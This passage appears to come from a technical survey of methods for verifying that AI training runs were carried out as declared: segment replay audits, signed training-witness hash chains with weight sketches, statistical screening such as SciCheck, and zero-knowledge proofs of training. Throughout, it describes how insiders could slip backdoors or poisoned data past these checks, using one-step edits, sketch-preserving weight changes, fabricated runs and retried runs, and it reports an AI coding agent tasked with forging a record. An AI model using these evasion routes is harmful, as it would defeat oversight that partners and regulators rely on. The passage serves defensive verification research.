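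A backdoor planted in a single step might not work. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning it takes several updates on poisoned data, but leave this for further study. In their experiments, poisoned samples made up 10% to 50% of each poisoned batch, and at least one batch in every five was poisoned. If an insider needed ten poisoned steps, replaying a random 1% of steps would still miss all of them about nine times out of ten.

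An insider could edit the weights directly in one step, without poisoning any documents. The auditors can look for large edits with little compute by measuring how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, then replaying the segments where they moved unusually far. A small edit could go unnoticed among normal updates.

The formula also assumes that auditors can replay any single step without extra computation. In practice they have to start from a checkpoint, so they replay whole segments. The chance of detection therefore depends on how many segments the insider altered. Open-1B has 810 segments, so checking eight covers about 1% of the run. If an insider altered 100 steps in 100 different segments, checking eight at random would find at least one altered segment with 65% probability. If all 100 steps were in one segment, the probability would be 1%. Nguyen and colleagues report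 the same limit for their own runs, where checking ten segments would catch a single altered one only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

Random sampling is therefore a good defence against cheating that continues for much of a run, such as skipping work or using the wrong mixture of data, but a poor one against a small change made once. To catch such a change, the partners need to replay every segment or guess well where an insider would act, for instance near a restart.

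### One GPU and many auditors

Gensyn plans for many auditors to collectively check every training step of Open-1B. Each auditor runs the audit program on a single device. The program repeats the whole cluster's work on a step in the original order and compares the result with the published hash.

In the main phase, a step took 28.0 seconds on 48 GPUs, or about 22 GPU-minutes. The full run took 27.8 days on the same GPUs, or about 1,330 GPU-days. By the earlier estimate, a single H100 would need about two and a half years to replay the whole run.

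If volunteers share the replay by choosing segments at random, many will repeat each other's work. On average they would replay about 5,900 segments before covering all 810, so somebody should assign the segments.

The other problem is that Gensyn publishes the hash of every step, so an auditor could copy a hash and report a match without running anything. To prevent this, each auditor could publish a hash of their own name joined to the replayed weights, for a step between two released checkpoints. Computing it requires those weights, and any other auditor who replayed the step could check it.

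Two partners in a confidential run couldn't use volunteers, but each could replay half the segments on its own machines. Together they would use as much compute as the run itself. Each would also have to trust the other's report on the half it didn't check, unless both replayed a few of the same segments as a test.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system checks steps during training, while the program still has the necessary state in memory. This avoids storing checkpoints for audits. Its record is a signed hash chain that begins with digests of the starting state, the training program and the checking software. For each update, the software adds:

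1. digests of the weights, optimizer state and batch before the update;
2. digests of the weights and optimizer state after it;
3. a pseudorandom number calculated from the record so far, which selects about 1% of updates for checking;
4. for a selected update, the result of running it again with the declared program.

The trainer can't predict which updates the software will select, because the selection depends on the digests of the finished update and on a secret key. The key changes after each use, so the trainer can't try variations of an update until one escapes selection.

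Hashing every weight at every step took up about a fifth of each main-phase step in Open-1B. Liu and Sharma hash a smaller summary, called a sketch. They multiply each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hash the products. For example, a row of four weights might have a sketch of two numbers:

w₁ + w₃ + w₄ and w₂ + w₃ + 2w₄

Changing any one or two weights changes at least one of these numbers. To keep both numbers the same, an insider has to alter at least three weights, for instance by raising w₃ by 1 and lowering w₁ and w₂ by 1. In general, if the sketch has l numbers per row, the insider must alter at least l + 1 weights in any row they change.

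When the software re-runs an update, it compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Undeclared data changes the optimizer state as well as the weights, so a re-run exposes it. The probability that k such updates all go undetected is at most 0.99ᵏ, as in the sampling formula. The proven guarantee is much weaker for an edit that changes only the weights and leaves the sketch the same. The re-run catches such an edit only if the chosen weight is one of those altered, and in a model with two billion weights the guaranteed chance of that can be almost zero.

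Liu and Sharma therefore tested such edits on a 100-million-weight model, optimizing them to change its behavior on chosen text while keeping its sketch as close as possible to the original. The sketch detected every attempt shown in their plots. This is encouraging, though a more inventive attacker might do better.

They also replaced, added and removed training sequences while checking 1% of updates. The system was almost certain to detect these changes at the amounts earlier research had found effective for poisoning, and the detection rates matched the theory. However, the changes were spread evenly over training, and the same theory predicts that poison confined to one update would escape detection 99% of the time.

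The system ran on models of 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. The overhead figures given earlier, at most 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory, come from jobs on two GPUs. The slowdown was smallest when the GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data, because the software could copy the state during the exchanges. Liu and Sharma expect the added time and memory to grow roughly in line with model size, but they haven't tested a large cluster.

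The guarantees depend on several assumptions about trust.

| Assumption | Why the system needs it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer can't forge, extract or alter the checking software | it runs on the trainer's own machines | a skilled team reverse-engineers it |
| The starting state hides nothing important | the record begins there | a backdoor in an existing model |
| The training program is small | a large program could contain undeclared data | the size limit is too generous |
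| Each run gets one registered attempt | a trainer could otherwise retry until no check finds the cheating | the verifier accepts excuses for abandoned runs |

The first assumption matters most in a joint project. The checking software is obfuscated, meaning its developers scrambled the code to make it hard to understand. Liu and Sharma gave it to an AI coding agent with instructions to forge a record, and the agent hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They don't claim that the protection is complete, and this test is weak evidence of what a government could do. A cryptographic proof could instead show that the checking software ran correctly, but this would be slower.

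Liu and Sharma estimate that a trainer would need about 100 full runs to get an altered one past the checks. By their formula, the number depends on how much the trainer altered. With 250 altered updates it would be about 12 runs, and with one altered update the first run would almost always pass. The rule that an abandoned run counts as a failure is therefore essential.

### Checks based on statistics

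*SciCheck* uses statistics from training to screen a run before replaying any of it. The verifying scientist trains a reference model and a second model, the judge, which learns the gradient statistics of honest training. The judge can detect tampering that affects every step. For example, randomly flipping the signs of 30% of the gradient's entries cuts one measure of consistent signal to 16% of its value in honest training.

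The judge failed on fabricated runs, in which a scientist stops training early and fills in the remaining statistics by copying genuine ones and adding a little noise. When Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of fabricated and honest runs, their statistical detectors rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, close to chance. Only replay caught these runs. If a tenth of a run was fabricated, replaying ten random segments should have missed it up to 35% of the time, and in the experiments it missed 31% to 47% of such runs. Catching 95% of these runs would take 29 segments.

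The whole procedure used 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to retrain the model, mostly because of the verifier's reference run. Replaying the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the largest models had only about 500,000 weights.

Choi and colleagues' data tests don't show that the trainer followed the declared procedure. According to *OVIG*, a trainer could use plausible data and still skip work or alter the computation. In Liu and Sharma's comparison, such a test also failed to detect added data reliably. Statistical tests don't need exact arithmetic or a complete record, so they are most useful for old runs like Pythia's, whose developers never planned for a replay.

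### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a version for training. The trainer commits to a model and a dataset, then proves that correct training on that dataset produced the model, while keeping both secret. The verifier checks a short proof without re-running the training.

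If the trainer proves every update, a single altered step can't go undetected, as it could if only a random sample of steps were checked. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* states that an accepted proof rules out swapped examples, skipped or reordered updates and changed settings, except with negligible probability and within the approximations of its arithmetic. The proof also hides the examples, gradients and optimizer state, but Balan and colleagues note that the public proof or the program that checks it contains the training procedure, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

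Proving time is the main obstacle. Liu and Sharma report that *zkDL* (2023), which claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training, takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving an Open-1B update would take up to 160 seconds, and proving the whole run would take about 150 days. Larger batches could take longer.

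Researchers have found several ways to reduce the work:

- Prove fine-tuning first. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls some forms of it the natural starting point, because only a small added component changes while the rest of the model stays fixed.
- Prove only a property of the result, such as that the model reaches a claimed loss on inputs the auditor picks. The cost then doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but a model with a backdoor could pass.
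- Prove a random sample of steps, as some of the systems that Balan and colleagues review do. A single altered step would then usually escape again.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that the approach can work for the largest models. Governments increasingly use training compute to decide which models to regulate, but Peigné and colleagues observe that governments must rely on developers' reports because no technical check of training exists. Liu and Sharma describe the proposal as a formal sketch that uses dedicated hardware, so it is a design for such a check that has not yet been demonstrated.

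*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats replay on isolated machines as its tentative first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature and become the better option. Both methods would use samples from records the developer had already committed to.

A proof would still pass if the committed dataset contained poisoned documents, as a replay would, or if the starting model had a hidden backdoor. It would also need commitments to much the same data, settings and states as a replay. Partners who keep a complete record now could therefore have the most sensitive steps proved later, provided the proof system can reproduce the run's rounding.
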